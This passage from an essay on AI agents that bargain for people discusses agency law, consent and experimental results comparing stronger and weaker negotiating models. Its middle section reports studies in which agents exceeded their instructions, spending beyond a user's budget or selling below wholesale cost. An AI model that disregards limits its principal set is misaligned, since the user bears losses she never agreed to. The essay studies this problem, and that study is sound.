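The principle also covers people who had no agent in the negotiation. If the two firms are competing shops, "cooperating" might mean keeping prices high. A mediator could then help both shops at the expense of customers, who never agreed to the arrangement.

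The narrower question in contract law is whether the principal has to honour the deal. Human agents can bind their principals by acting within their authority. They can sometimes do so even when they exceed it, if the principal's conduct gave the other side good reason to think they had authority to make the deal. The principal may then be able to recover the loss from the agent.

A program has no money to repay losses it causes. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. Anthropic overstates the gap when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", but the existing rules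 leave it less clear who should bear the loss when an agent disregards its instructions.

AI agents sometimes disregard the rules their principals accepted. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Some buyers' agents spent more than the user's budget or more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost.

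Suppose a user sets a $500 limit and her agent agrees to pay $600. Her prior consent does not justify holding her to the deal, because she did not agree to spend that much. But the seller could not see her limit and may have a good claim that she has to pay, since she chose the agent. A limit that her bank enforces would protect her better than one that appears only in the agent's instructions.

### When one side has a better agent

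Anthropic also secretly compared two models. It set up four copies of its employee market and used one for the real exchange. In two copies, including the real one, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. But participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

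Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. The principal may matter more in other settings, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a study by Imas and colleagues in which results varied substantially between principals.

Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the price more for sellers' agents than for buyers'. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, the weakest model, while changing the buyer's model altered it by at most 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5. Buyers' agents also gave in more readily when the user had set a larger budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price. These models are now old, so their rankings matter less than the existence of such gaps.

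A user may find it hard to tell which agent is better. Larger versions of one model family got better deals in Zhu's experiments, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance across the models it tested.

People have always hired negotiators of different ability, and a client usually cannot cancel a contract just because the other side had a better lawyer. Someone who knowingly picks a cheap agent has accepted a similar risk. But Anthropic's participants did not know which model they had, and most could not have worked it out from their results. By Stone and Mittelstadt's standard, consent requires some idea of the likely results. People who don't notice that they got a worse deal won't complain about it, so high satisfaction is weak evidence that the deal was fair.

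A safe Pareto improvement would not help people with weaker agents, because it preserves whatever advantage the stronger agent already had. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses other remedies, such as a basic agent for everyone, or credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says a solution is unlikely to be easy, but that agents could also reduce online platforms' power over their users. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that patterns of use will be much harder to change once they are established.

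Principals could also choose a procedure in which bargaining skill matters less. Suppose a neutral program sets a price of $50 for the bicycle, and the sale goes ahead only if both agents accept. Neither agent can gain by bluffing, so Haiku should do about as well as Opus. However, someone has to decide how the program sets the price, and a sale that would benefit both sides will fail if the buyer would pay at most $45 and the seller would accept as little as $40.

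### Approving every deal

A principal who reads and approves each deal has consented to its actual terms, but this review can reduce the total gain from bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could use an AI system as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The AI's proposals created more total gain than the ones people wrote themselves, but people who used it as an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. The delegate did better because it acted without this review. The evidence that individuals gained by delegating was only suggestive.

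Someone deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know that delegating can lead others to offer worse terms. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as AI agents earned £0.16 less per round than those labelled as human, and players labelled as having delegated to AI earned about £0.15 less.

Most people would want to read a contract for a house, but few would want to approve a purchase as small as the $3 bag of ping-pong balls that one of Anthropic's agents bought. A principal could ask to approve only deals above $200. They would then be consenting to the terms of the large deals, but only to the method for the small ones. An agent that makes thousands of small deals can still lose a lot of money.
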